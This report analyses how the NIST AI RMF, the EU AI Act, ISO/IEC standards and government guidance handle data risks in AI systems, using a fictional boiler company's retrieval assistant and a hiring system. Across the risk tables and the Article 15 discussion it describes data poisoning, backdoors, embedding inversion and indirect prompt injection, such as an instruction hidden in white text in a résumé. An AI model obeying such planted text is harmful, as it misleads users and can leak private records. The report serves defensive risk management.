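NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into functions, categories and numbered subcategories. The Govern function covers policies, responsibilities, training, an inventory of the organisation's AI systems and plans for failures in third-party data. In Map, staff establish what a system is for, what it consists of and whom it could harm. In Measure, they choose tests for the mapped risks, starting with the most significant, and record any risk they can't measure. In Manage, they decide whether to reduce, transfer (to an insurer, for example), avoid or accept each risk.

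Govern continues alongside the other three functions. NIST expects most organisations to start Map once governance is in place, and to return to it as the system or its uses change. By the end of Map, they should know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead with the system.

Testing tends to miss the same risks that mapping missed. The Measure subcategories on security (MEASURE 2.7) and privacy (MEASURE 2.10) both concern risks "as identified in the map function", so testers who follow them may never examine a data source that the mapping left out.

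### Map, worked through for one company

A fictional company with 400 employees installs and repairs gas boilers. It has fine-tuned a purchased language model on 40,000 old support tickets so that its assistant diagnoses faults the way experienced staff do. The assistant also searches a single vector store that holds the staff wiki, the boiler manufacturers' manuals and the company's personnel files. All employees can edit the wiki and use the assistant, and the software that loaded the files into the store did not copy their permissions.

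The first category, MAP 1, covers the system's context, including its purpose, its users, the laws that apply and the setting where people will use it. The company writes that technicians look up faults and gas settings on site, while office staff ask about leave and pay. These groups need different documents, which is a reason to question the shared store. The company also has to record how much risk it will tolerate (MAP 1.5) and what it requires of the system (MAP 1.6). NIST's sample requirement, "the system shall respect the privacy of its users", is too vague to test. A better one for this company would be that the assistant never shows employees a personnel record they couldn't open in the original system.

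In MAP 2, the company categorises the system. MAP 2.1 calls for a record of the system's tasks and methods, such as classifiers, generative models and recommenders. The entry should say that the company fine-tuned the model and that the assistant retrieves documents, because each gives an attacker a different way to compromise the system. "Generative model" alone would be correct but would leave out both facts.

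MAP 2.3, the subcategory that deals most directly with datasets, covers "data collection and selection (e.g., availability, representativeness, suitability)". It calls for a record of how the company chose the tickets, which ones it left out and why. NIST places this under scientific integrity and testing. A poisoned dataset could meet all three criteria. If a customer planted 200 tickets, they would make up 0.5% of the total and the dataset would look about as representative as before, but Wan and colleagues needed as few as 100 poisoned examples in their fine-tuning experiments. The company should therefore also record who submitted each ticket.

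Under MAP 3, the company compares the system's benefits with its costs, including those of errors. In a trial, it finds that only 3% of questions need a personnel file. The company also documents the assistant's scope under MAP 3.3, which is a natural point for managers to ask whether those files belong in it.

Under MAP 4, the company maps the risks and benefits of every component. The assistant's components include the bought-in model, the embedding model, the vector store and its hosting company, and the four data sources. MAP 4.1 calls for a documented method of mapping their technical and legal risks, "including the use of third-party data or software". That phrase applies to the manuals, which come from outside, but the company also maps the risks of the wiki and the personnel files.

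MAP 4.2 calls for a list of the "internal risk controls for components of the AI system". For the wiki, the company might write "staff login, edit history, no review before a page goes live". Only six people can open the personnel files in the original system, but the vector store has no equivalent restriction. An employee who has to list the controls for both systems will probably notice that one is missing.

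MAP 5 deals with impacts. Under MAP 5.1, the company records the "likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact", usually in a risk register, a table with a row for each risk. It bases its estimates on evidence such as expected use, experience with similar systems, public incident reports and comments from outsiders. Under MAP 5.2, it also records who will stay in touch with the people affected, who in this case include technicians, customers and manufacturers.

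The company's register might look like this. The likelihoods and costs are invented.

| Data source | Who can write | Who can read | What could go wrong | Likelihood in a year | Cost if it happens | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support tickets | Customers; support staff | Support staff; the contractor who prepares the data | A customer plants tickets that teach the model bad advice | 1% | $200,000 | Head of support |
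| Support tickets | Customers; support staff | The same people, and anyone to whom the model repeats a ticket | The model reveals a customer's address or door code | 10% | $50,000 | Head of support |
| Staff wiki | All employees | All employees | A technician follows a false or outdated instruction | 60% | $10,000 | Technical manager |
| Manufacturers' manuals | Manufacturers; anyone who breaks into their download sites | All employees | An altered manual gives an unsafe gas setting | 0.5% | $2,000,000 | Purchasing manager |
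| Personnel files | Personnel staff; job applicants, through their résumés | Six personnel staff in the original system; all employees through the assistant | An employee sees a colleague's pay or medical record | 80% | $40,000 | Head of personnel |
| The whole vector store | Intake software; administrators | Administrators; the hosting company | A thief copies the store and recovers text from its embeddings | 2% | $300,000 | IT manager |

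Multiplying likelihood by cost is a simple way to compare the rows. The personnel files come to $32,000 a year and the manuals to $10,000. The wiki and the stolen store come to $6,000 each, leaked customer details to $5,000 and planted tickets to $2,000.

The personnel files would still rank first if the true likelihood were only a third of the estimate. The estimate for the manuals is much less certain, because the company is unlikely to find many public reports of altered boiler manuals. At a likelihood of 2% instead of 0.5%, the manuals would come to $40,000 and rank first. Altered manuals are also the risk most likely to cause a death, which a ranking by money can obscure. It would make sense for the company to examine the manuals more closely before relying on the ranking.

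### Following the data between sources

Each row of the register covers one source, but data move between sources, and better estimates wouldn't fix this weakness. Support staff paste useful tickets into the wiki, so a customer can in effect write to the wiki without an account. Technicians paste the assistant's answers there too. If an answer is wrong, the store holds a second copy of the error, which may help the error outnumber the correct text in later search results.

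To find these routes, the company can draw an arrow for every place where a person or a program copies data, then follow the arrows backwards from the assistant. Anyone who can write at the start of a chain can influence the text that reaches the assistant, unless someone checks it on the way. The company can also follow the arrows forwards from the personnel files to see who might read them.

A planted instruction in one document may also lead the model to disclose another, as happened with EchoLeak. If n sources share a store, there are n(n − 1) possible pairs in which one source carries the instruction and a different one is exposed. The wiki, manuals and personnel files make six such pairs. Removing the personnel files leaves two, both involving only documents that all employees may already read.

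At the end of Map, this company's best decision is probably to leave the personnel files out. That would remove the largest expected cost in the register and the most worrying combinations, and the assistant would lose only 3% of its questions. A company whose staff relied heavily on such files would have to compare the cost of removing them with the cost of enforcing permissions at every search.

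### What the Generative AI Profile adds

A profile applies the framework to a particular technology or setting. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), better known as the Generative AI Profile or AI 600-1, describes 12 risks of generative AI and suggests numbered actions to address them.

The profile covers data poisoning under Information Security and defines it as an attack in which "an adversary compromises a training dataset used by a model" to manipulate the model's output or operation. It classifies planting prompts in data that an application is likely to retrieve as indirect prompt injection, as does NIST's attack taxonomy. The definition of data poisoning could therefore cover an attack on the boiler company's tickets but not one on its wiki. A wiki page that simply states the wrong gas pressure fits neither definition well. The profile also mentions that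 researchers have stolen proprietary data through indirect injection, which should alert anyone mapping risks to the danger of keeping the wiki and the personnel files together.

Several of the suggested actions concern data from third parties or provenance, the record of where data came from and what was done to them. The last column applies these actions to the boiler company.

| Action | What NIST suggests | What the company could do |
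|---|---|---|
| MP-2.1-001 | Establish how staff determine where data came from | Record the author or supplier of every text |
| MP-2.1-002 | Test data flows, from original sources through each transformation | Follow a wiki page from the editor to the assistant's answer |
| MP-2.2-001 | Document which upstream data the system relies on, and whether other systems rely on it | List the manuals, and note that staff paste answers into the wiki |
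| GV-6.1-008 | Keep records of changes that third parties make to content | Log the source and date of each new manual |
| MP-4.1-007 | Re-evaluate models built on third-party models | Test the bought-in model again after fine-tuning |
| MG-3.1-002 | Test for supply-chain risks such as data poisoning and malware | Check the bought-in model and the contractor's copy of the tickets |
| MG-3.1-003 | Reassess risks after fine-tuning or adding retrieval | Repeat the mapping before adding a source to the store |

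These actions fill much of the gap left by Map. MP-2.1-002, in particular, would lead the company to the arrows between its sources.

These actions are easy to miss, though. NIST labels each action with the risks it addresses, and it discusses data poisoning under Information Security. A security team that filtered the tables by that label would miss at least five of the seven actions above: MP-2.1-001, MP-2.2-001, GV-6.1-008, MG-3.1-003 and MP-2.1-002, which is labeled Intellectual Property and Data Privacy instead.

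Searching for "provenance", by contrast, returns too much. Many of the provenance actions concern model outputs, such as whether people can recognise an AI-generated picture. The working group that informed the profile concentrated on four topics, including content provenance. Its recommendations on watermarks and deepfakes are of little use to someone who wants to know who edited a wiki page.

In the profile, MP-1.1-001 includes RAG among the data sources to consider when a company defines a system's purpose. In MS-2.5-005, NIST tells testers to verify that RAG data is "grounded", which presumably means based on reliable sources. But MG-3.1-001 lists RAG with filtering and background checks as something to apply to third-party AI. NIST thus treats retrieval partly as a remedy for a model's errors, much as OWASP does when it recommends a vector database for user-supplied information.

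Embeddings appear only as a way to explain a model's output or as a possible source of bias. None of the suggested actions mentions a vector store or the recovery of text from embeddings. The actions closest to the company's largest expected loss are MP-4.1-001 and MP-4.1-009, which concern finding personal data in a model's output. A filter that detects such data could stop a medical record from reaching a technician, but it could also block the same record when a personnel officer asks for it, because whether a disclosure is a leak depends on who is asking.

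### Newer NIST documents in late 2026

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists version 1.0 as under revision. A company that cites MAP 4.1 should name the version, because the numbering may change. NIST is planning a profile for critical infrastructure and published a concept note for it in April 2026.

A separate draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), deals more directly with security by applying NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and protecting against attackers who use AI. For each area, it proposes a priority for every subcategory of the Cybersecurity Framework, from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational).

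Four of their recommendations for securing AI systems would change the boiler company's map:

- Under GV.SC-01 (priority 2), they count "both training and inference input" as part of the supply chain. Inference input is whatever the model receives at run time, so this would cover retrieved wiki pages and manuals as well as tickets.
- Under ID.AM-07 (priority 1), they recommend keeping track of where datasets came from and how software transformed them for training. They warn that modified data could be a sign of poisoning.
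- Under ID.AM-03 (priority 1), they recommend sorting network traffic into four groups: traffic from staff, from ordinary automated processes, from internal AI tools and from outside. They also see value in watching the traffic around dataset sources and model registries, the sites or servers from which an organisation obtains its models.
- Under ID.RA-04 (priority 1), they list data poisoning, data leakage and "error-amplifying feedback loops" among the ways in which AI systems can fail or come under attack. The technicians' habit of pasting answers into the wiki could create such a loop.

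Retrieved text is easier to place here than in the Generative AI Profile, because a company can record its wiki as a supplier of data without first deciding whether a false page is poisoning or injection. The network records would help with some routes, such as a download from a manufacturer's site. But when a support worker pastes a customer's message into the wiki, the traffic looks like any other staff edit, so the company would still have to ask people how they work.

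Megas and colleagues released this draft for comment in December 2025, and it may change a good deal. NIST is still reviewing comments, according to its page for the project, which is now called the *Cyber SI Profile*. The agency held three online working sessions on the profile in April and May 2026.

The third project is the least advanced. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, and an overlay adapts a selection of them to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes five overlays, including one for LLM assistants. NIST renamed the project in October 2026. So far NIST has published a concept paper and an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, which covers systems such as classifiers. It originally aimed to issue a first public draft early in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025.

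The planned overlays are meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so they should cover both data poisoning and leaks from a vector store. NIST's examples of the components they will cover include training data, test data and model weights, but not document stores. Until the overlay for LLM assistants appears, the boiler company has no NIST list of controls written for a system like its own.

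### Whether Map says which data to examine

A security engineer could object that NIST tells organisations to map their risks without saying which data flows to examine. Two companies with identical assistants could both follow the Map function carefully and produce different risk registers if one examined every data source and the other examined only data bought from third parties.

NIST would answer that Map was not meant to be sufficient by itself. In the Core, NIST states that the actions "do not constitute a checklist" and directs readers to the AI RMF Playbook, a companion set of suggested actions. Profiles add detail for particular technologies, and threat lists describe the attacks. Megas and colleagues recommend OWASP, ATLAS and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, for information about threats. MITRE's *SAFE-AI* already combines NIST standards with the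 threats in ATLAS.

The boiler company's register is a small test of both positions. The table shows what might lead a mapper to identify each of the register's six risks.

| Risk | Closest part of Map | What the Generative AI Profile adds | Entry in a threat list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted tickets | MAP 2.3, data collection | Data poisoning by name | ATLAS, *Poison Training Data* |
| Customer details repeated by the model | MAP 4.1, component risks | Leaks of memorised training data | OWASP DSGAI01, Sensitive Data Leakage |
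| False wiki page | MAP 4.1, component risks | Tests of data flows | ATLAS, *RAG Poisoning* |
| Altered manual | MAP 4.1, third-party data | Records of third-party changes | ATLAS, *RAG Poisoning* |
| Colleague's personnel file | MAP 4.2, controls on components | Checks for personal data in output | OWASP LLM08:2025, cross-context leaks |
| Text recovered from stolen embeddings | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | OWASP LLM08:2025, embedding inversion |

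A careful employee could find the first five risks with Map alone, because each concerns a source that the company already knows it uses. The profile makes these risks harder to overlook. But neither Map nor the profile would alert an employee to embedding inversion if they had never heard of it. They would need OWASP's list, since ATLAS doesn't appear to include the attack.

The objection is therefore fair when Map is used alone, but much weaker when Map is combined with a profile and a suitable threat list. NIST also has a good reason to keep the detail out of the framework. It released version 1.0 in January 2023, before most companies had built assistants that search their documents, so a fixed list of data flows from that time would probably have left out the vector store. OWASP and MITRE can update their lists much faster.

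NIST lets organisations choose their additional material, and on its control overlays page it tells them that they may borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions from the Playbook and overlays as apply to them. The drawback of this flexibility is that a company can truthfully say it uses the AI RMF without ever having consulted a threat list. A customer who wants to know whether a supplier has mapped its data risks should ask which profile and threat lists it used, in which editions, and whether it has a diagram of how data move between its sources.

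## Data-risk duties in laws, standards and government guidance

NIST leaves each company to decide which data to map, but the European Union's AI Act, the main ISO/IEC standards and recent government guidance assign duties for particular data. Of these, only the AI Act is binding. The Act and the government texts apply the term "data poisoning" to training data. Any protection for a document store depends on broader wording elsewhere in each text.

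### Who has duties under the AI Act, and from when

The AI Act puts most duties on providers, who develop an AI system or model and supply it under their own name, and fewer on deployers, who use a system in their work. An organisation that builds a system for itself is both provider and deployer, because the Act's definitions include supply "for own use", as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

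The main data rules cover only high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its purpose, such as choosing whom to hire (Annex III), or because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device (Annex I). If the boiler company operated in the EU, its assistant would probably fall into neither category, even though an altered manual could lead a technician to make a fatal mistake. Technicians consult the assistant, but it isn't part of a boiler.

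Suppose instead that an employer fine-tunes a purchased language model on 20,000 past job applications and its recruiters' decisions, then uses it to rank new applicants. The system also searches a vector store that holds the new résumés and the employer's hiring policy. This is a high-risk use, and the employer is both provider and deployer.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. An amending law postponed them on 27 July 2026, days before most of them would have taken effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The law itself, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the late preparation of technical standards as one reason. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the law did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models.

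| Duties | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III, including hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of products in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

### Training, validation and testing data under Article 10

*Article 10* requires providers that train models for high-risk systems to use training, validation and testing data sets that meet certain quality criteria. The Act defines training data as data used to train an AI system by "fitting its learnable parameters", so the term includes fine-tuning data. Developers use validation data to adjust the training process and testing data to confirm that the finished system works before release.

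The employer therefore needs a data governance process for its 20,000 applications that covers the relevant design choices, where the applications came from, and how staff labelled and cleaned them. The law, as quoted in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025), requires the data to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible". This is more lenient than the European Commission's *Article 10*, a web page with a non-binding summary, which describes the required data as "free of errors", something no employer could guarantee.

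Article 10 does not mention poisoning. Like NIST's MAP 2.3, it mostly concerns whether data suit their purpose, so a poisoned data set could still appear to meet its criteria. The record of origin would be more useful, because it could help the employer find every application from a suspect source.

The provider must also describe its data sets in the technical documentation required by Annex IV, and keep that documentation for ten years. VDE, a German engineering association, says the documentation includes the data's origin, labelling, cleaning and version history. VDE assigns this work to deployers, but Article 11 assigns it to providers.

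*Knowledge Base Governance*, a guide from the compliance vendor Standard Intelligence, acknowledges that retrieved documents don't fit neatly into Article 10's three categories. It still argues that the "regulatory intent is clear" and that companies must govern any data that materially influence a high-risk system's output. This goes further than the text. The Act has a separate term, input data, for data "on the basis of which the system produces an output". A retrieved résumé fits that definition well, but Article 10 does not include input data.

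Article 26(4) of the EU AI Act puts a lighter duty on deployers. A deployer that controls the input data must ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. An employer, for example, controls its hiring policy but not what applicants write. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Neither duty requires them to record where each stored document came from.

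Testing creates a partial exception. If the employer tests the system on a copy of the store before launch, that copy would arguably count as testing data, so Article 10 would cover the documents in it but not those added to the store later.

### Whether Article 15 covers a poisoned store

Article 15(5), on cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. For weaknesses specific to AI, the provider's measures "shall include, where appropriate" protection against the problems listed in the provision, which the European Commission reproduces online as *Article 15*.

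The table applies this wording to three attacks on the employer's vector store. In the first, an applicant uses white text to hide an instruction in a résumé. In the second, an intruder plants a forged hiring policy that rules out anyone without a driving licence. In the third, a thief turns stolen embeddings back into text.

| Wording in Article 15(5) | Hidden instruction | Forged policy | Inverted embeddings |
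|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulating the training data set ("data poisoning") | No | No | No |
| Manipulating pre-trained components used in training ("model poisoning") | No | No | No |
| Inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake | Probably | Disputed | No |
| Confidentiality attacks | Only if the model reveals data | No | Yes |
| Model flaws | Arguably, since the model confuses data with instructions | No | No |
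| The general duty to withstand third parties | Depends on the meaning of "unauthorised" | Yes | No, because the outputs don't change |

The argument that the Act covers planted text depends mainly on the word "inputs". A retrieved document fits the Act's definition of input data whether it comes from a user or a store, and the attacker designed the planted text to produce a wrong result.

A provider that wanted a narrower reading could point out that "inputs" is followed in brackets by "adversarial examples or model evasion", terms researchers mostly use for inputs altered to fool a classifier, such as a road sign with a misleading sticker. The provider could add that the forged policy does not cause the *model* to make a mistake, because the model correctly applies a document that is wrong.

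Both points are reasonable readings of one item, but they don't remove the general duty, which concerns the system's outputs and doesn't require a mistake by the model. The list is also open-ended, since the measures only have to "include" the ones it names. Recital 76, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, mentions attacks that exploit vulnerabilities in a system's "digital assets" or its underlying computing infrastructure. A vector store is clearly a digital asset. Recitals impose no duties, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

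Machine-learning research also supports the broader reading. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) summarises work in which unwanted changes in output can come from the model, its training data or its input data. Protecting only the training data would leave the model and the input data unprotected.

It is harder to decide who counts as an unauthorised third party. The employer invited the applicant to send a résumé, but it makes more sense to ask whether the employer authorised the attempt to change the ranking. Many attacks on AI systems arrive through channels open to the public, and the general duty would do little if using such a channel made the attacker "authorised". A recruiter who forges the policy isn't a third party in the ordinary sense, so the general duty may not cover that case.

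Article 15 therefore probably covers an outsider's attack on a retrieval store, though not under the name "data poisoning". White & Case reports that many of the technical standards are still in development, so providers don't yet have an official answer. Even if Article 15 does cover such attacks, the employer would have to defend the store but not to keep the records of origin that Article 10 requires for training data.

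Article 15(4) covers accidents. It requires providers to make high-risk systems as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment, which would include an outdated hiring policy. It also covers feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs, but only in systems that "continue to learn" after release. Recruiters would create such a loop if they pasted the system's assessments into the vector store, but a provider could argue that the system was not learning because the model's parameters would stay the same.

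### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The company that trained the employer's bought-in model has its own duties, which already apply. Under Article 53, providers of general-purpose models generally have to document their training data, including where the data came from, and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to:

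- evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, and document those tests;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them to the authorities;
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Article 55 does not mention poisoning or data sets. Recital 115 suggests securing data sets as one way to protect a model, but leaves the choice to the provider. Adversarial tests may also miss a backdoor. The employer's vector store falls outside Article 55 because the cybersecurity duty covers the model, not the applications that other companies build on it.

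### Three ISO/IEC standards

ISO/IEC 42001 covers more of the data path than the AI Act does, but it requires less of organisations. Its Annex A lists controls that a certified organisation must either adopt or justify leaving out. Four of them cover the acquisition, quality, provenance and preparation of data.

| Control | What the organisation has to define or document | Does it cover a retrieval store? |
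|---|---|---|
| A.7.3, acquisition | How it obtains and selects the data its AI systems use | Yes |
| A.7.4, quality | Quality requirements for data used to develop and operate the systems | Yes |
| A.7.5, provenance | A process for recording where data came from, throughout their life | Yes |
| A.7.6, preparation | How it chooses methods for preparing data | Probably, since splitting and embedding documents prepares them for search |

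For the employer, A.7.5 would fill the gap that Article 10 leaves, because the résumés and policies in the store are data that the system uses. But the standard doesn't specify how detailed the records must be. One certified company might log the author and date of every document, while another might note only that its documents come from "internal sources". A customer relying on the certificate would need to ask for the records.

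VDE names ISO/IEC 42001 among the standards that offer practical guidance on the AI Act's data rules, but certification does not prove compliance with the Act. Only European standards that the Commission has formally listed for the purpose provide a legal presumption of compliance.

ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) gives guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect people and society. An assessor describes the system, its data and their quality, who could be affected, and what harm might follow from failure or misuse. The data includes retrieved documents. In the hiring example, the assessment would record that a forged policy could prevent qualified people from being hired, but it would not cover how to keep the forgery out.

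ISO/IEC 27090, the newest of the three, deals directly with attacks on AI systems. ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026), the Serbian standards body's catalogue entry, gives its publication date as 14 October 2026. The standard informs organisations that develop or use AI about threats but imposes no requirements. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, an independent guide to security standards, it covers at least a dozen threats, including data and model poisoning, membership inference and prompt injection. Each gets about a page on what it is, the damage it could do, and how to detect and limit it. An annex maps the attacks to stages of a system's life and the assets they affect.

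ISO27001security's examples of threats covered by ISO/IEC 27090 include prompt injection, which would cover the white-text résumé, but they don't mention vector stores or embedding inversion. The site also criticises the standard for largely ignoring accidents and insiders. The boiler company's most expensive risk was an employee accidentally seeing a colleague's file, so ISO/IEC 27090 would be a poor choice as the company's only threat list.

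### The agencies' guidance on AI data security

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and their partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK published *AI Data Security* (2025), voluntary guidance that covers three areas of risk. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages the defence industry, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance.

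The first is the data supply chain. Whoever takes in a dataset should check it for malicious or inaccurate material and sign it on arrival. A company that takes in a finished model should ask the developer to certify that the training data contained no *known* compromised data. This is weak assurance, because a developer could truthfully certify it even if the data contained a backdoor that nobody had found.

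The second area is maliciously modified data, which includes poisoning. The agencies also discuss missing descriptions of data, statistical bias and accidental duplicates here, although none of these requires malice.

The third is data drift, a gradual change in the data that a working system receives, which makes its model less accurate. For example, a supplier might switch from miles to kilometres. The agencies suggest that slow changes in performance probably indicate drift, while abrupt ones are more likely to indicate an attack. This is a doubtful guide for LLM applications, because backdoors stay hidden in normal use and memory poisoning can be gradual. Correcting an important page in a document store could also change the answers overnight without any attack.

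The agencies' provenance measures are the most concrete in any of these texts. They rely on two tools. A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. A digital signature links that code to a key that only one person or organisation should hold. The employer could use them like this:

1. It hashes and signs the original set of 20,000 applications.
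2. When a recruiter corrects a label, the software stores the correction as a new entry, signed by the recruiter, and keeps the old one.
3. The entries go into an append-only ledger, a record that users can add to but not rewrite.
4. Before each training run, the software verifies the database's certificate. If the check fails, it stops the run and staff audit the data.

These records would reveal a secret change and help staff find out who made it, but they wouldn't show whether an application was truthful when it arrived.

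The agencies recommend tracking the provenance of data used for "training and operating" AI systems, which would include a retrieval store. Their recommendation on signatures is narrower and would leave the store out, because it covers data used in training, fine-tuning and other processes that "affect model parameters". This difference may be an oversight, since *AI Data Security* never mentions retrieval stores or embeddings. Companies can still sign their stored documents.

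The agencies also advise giving a system's output the same classification as its input, which may restrict a shared store more than they intended. If the boiler company's assistant retrieved a personnel file, its answer would have to be as confidential as the file. Staff could hardly use the assistant under that rule, which is another reason to keep personnel files out of the store.

The agencies suggest adding clean training data to "outnumber" poisoned examples if there are few of them. This advice now looks weak, because five months later Souly's team found that a larger training set did not noticeably raise the number of poisoned documents needed to create a backdoor.

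### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The UK Government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary. ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned it into *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), better known as EN 304 223, which keeps the code's 13 principles and most of its wording. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the European standard and withdraw any conflicting standard, but companies can still choose whether to follow it.

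Both texts distinguish developers, who create or adapt a system, from system operators, who run it. They also give duties to data custodians, who control the permissions and integrity of data that a system needs "to function". This definition includes whoever manages a document store. In the hiring example, the employer has all three roles. ETSI notes that developers can be providers under the AI Act and operators can be deployers.

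In the table, "shall" marks a requirement for anyone who claims to follow the text, and "should" a recommendation.

| Duty | Who | Does it cover a retrieval store? |
|---|---|---|
| Shall keep an inventory of assets and the connections between them | Developers, operators and custodians | Yes |
| Shall protect sensitive data, "such as training or test data", from unauthorised access | The same three, and end-users | Yes, if its contents are sensitive |
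| Shall check and clean data and inputs | Developers, operators and custodians | Yes, but only at certain times |
| Shall limit the system's permissions on other data sources to what it needs | Developers and operators | Yes |
| Shall keep an audit trail of models, datasets and prompts | Developers | Probably, as a dataset "incorporated into the system" |
| Shall document how they obtained public training data; should include the web address and date | Developers | No |

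The duty to check data applies when developers design the model and again when they revise it after user feedback or continuous learning. This timing suits training data, which change when someone retrains the model. But a document store can change every hour without any revision to the model, so a company could comply with the wording without ever checking newly added documents, such as résumés.

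The limit on permissions would help the boiler company, whose assistant can read personnel files it rarely needs. However, it controls only what the system can open, not what it may show a particular user.

Another provision requires developers to keep training data in their training and development environments unless the data come from public sources. The boiler company fine-tuned its model on support tickets, and staff also paste useful tickets into the wiki that its assistant searches. Read literally, the rule would prohibit this, because it puts private training data in a live system. The rule makes sense as protection against leaks, but it would also forbid harmlessly copying a ticket that all employees may read.

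The UK and ETSI texts define data poisoning as putting malicious data into "training datasets". The *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (Sotiropoulos), a companion guide that the UK government commissioned, defines both embeddings and retrieval-augmented generation but keeps the same definition of poisoning. One of its scenarios is a law firm that combines a language model with its confidential casework. If someone planted a false precedent in those files, the attack would not count as data poisoning under the guide's definition. It could count as prompt injection, since the code's definition of a prompt includes "context for the desired output".

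### Which data each text covers

Embeddings are the least protected of the four kinds of data in this table. No duty in the AI Act, the agencies' guidance, the UK code or the ETSI standard explicitly mentions them, so a company has to rely on general wording about confidentiality or sensitive data.

| Text | Training data | Fine-tuning data | Retrieved data | Embeddings in a store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
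| AI Act, Article 10 | Yes | Yes | No, except arguably a copy used for testing | No |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, by name | Yes | Probably, as inputs or under the general duty | Not named; covered as a confidentiality attack |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Indirectly, through the model's security | Indirectly, if the model's provider does the fine-tuning | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001, Annex A | Yes | Yes | Yes, as data the system uses | Not named; arguably covered as prepared data |
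| ISO/IEC 42005 | Yes | Yes | Yes, as part of the system's data | Not named |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Yes | Probably, as training data | Partly, through prompt injection | Not among ISO27001security's examples |
| *AI Data Security* | Yes | Yes, by name | Provenance yes; signatures no | Not named; general advice on encryption and access applies |
| UK code and EN 304 223 | Yes | Yes, by name | Yes for inventory and access; no for records of source | Not named; covered if sensitive |

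## The controls the frameworks prescribe, and how well they work

Laws and standards mostly set goals and let companies choose the controls. OWASP, NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance and Google give more specific advice. The table groups their main controls by the point at which each acts, because that largely determines what it can stop.

| Point | Main controls | Who recommends them |
|---|---|---|
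| Before ingestion | Vetting sources, provenance records, bills of materials, hashes and signatures | OWASP's poisoning and vector entries; the AI Controls Matrix; SAIF; the agencies' *AI Data Security* |
| In training | Filtering, monitoring, tests for backdoors | OWASP's poisoning entry; NIST's attack taxonomy; the AI Controls Matrix; SAIF |
| In the store | Partitions, permissions, encryption | OWASP's vector entry; FINOS; SAIF, through general data access controls |
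| At retrieval | Permission checks, validation of retrieved text, logs | OWASP's vector entry |
| After the answer | Limits on what the model can do, human approval, checks on output | NIST's attack taxonomy; OWASP's Excessive Agency entry; SAIF |

The AI Controls Matrix is the longest of these lists, with 243 controls in 18 domains. They include data provenance, data integrity checks, and the prevention and detection of data poisoning. SAIF covers similar topics with far fewer controls, none of which has "embeddings" or "vector stores" in its name.

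OWASP's data security guide is easier for a small company to use. It sorts the measures for each of its 21 risks into three tiers (Foundational, Hardening and Advanced) and labels each measure Buy, Build or Both. The boiler company, which bought its model but built its own document store, would need both Buy and Build measures. The tiers reflect how mature an organisation's security is, so an Advanced measure isn't necessarily more effective than a Foundational one.

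### Before the data come in

A hash reveals later changes to a file but not faults that were already there, which matters in several of the attacks described earlier.

| Event | Does a hash check catch it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone buys an expired domain and swaps the images in a dataset | Yes, if the dataset's publisher recorded hashes of the originals | The new images produce different codes |
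| An intruder alters a boiler manual on the manufacturer's site | Only if the intruder can't also replace the hash | A signature is safer, unless the intruder has the signing key |
| Someone edits Wikipedia just before a snapshot | No | The hash describes the malicious version |
| Someone uploads an edited model under a misleading name | No | The file matches the hash that its uploader published |
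| A customer submits a false support ticket | No | The ticket was false from the start |

Strict checks also reject harmless files. Websites routinely resize and recompress pictures, and each change produces a new hash. Carlini's team acknowledged this problem when it proposed hashes as a defence for image datasets. Staff wiki pages are also supposed to change, so the company would have to calculate a new hash after every approved edit, and the check would not catch a harmful edit that had been approved.

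A bill of materials lists the datasets, models and software that went into a system. OWASP recommends using one to track where data came from and how they changed, along with version control for datasets. Neither control detects poisoned data, but both can help a company find every model trained on a dataset that a supplier later reports as compromised. The record's reliability also depends on the person who wrote it. According to Respan (2026), a vendor of AI testing tools, OWASP's 2026 Supply Chain entry gives hashes and signatures more weight than documentation, because a model's documentation can describe its origin but not guarantee it.

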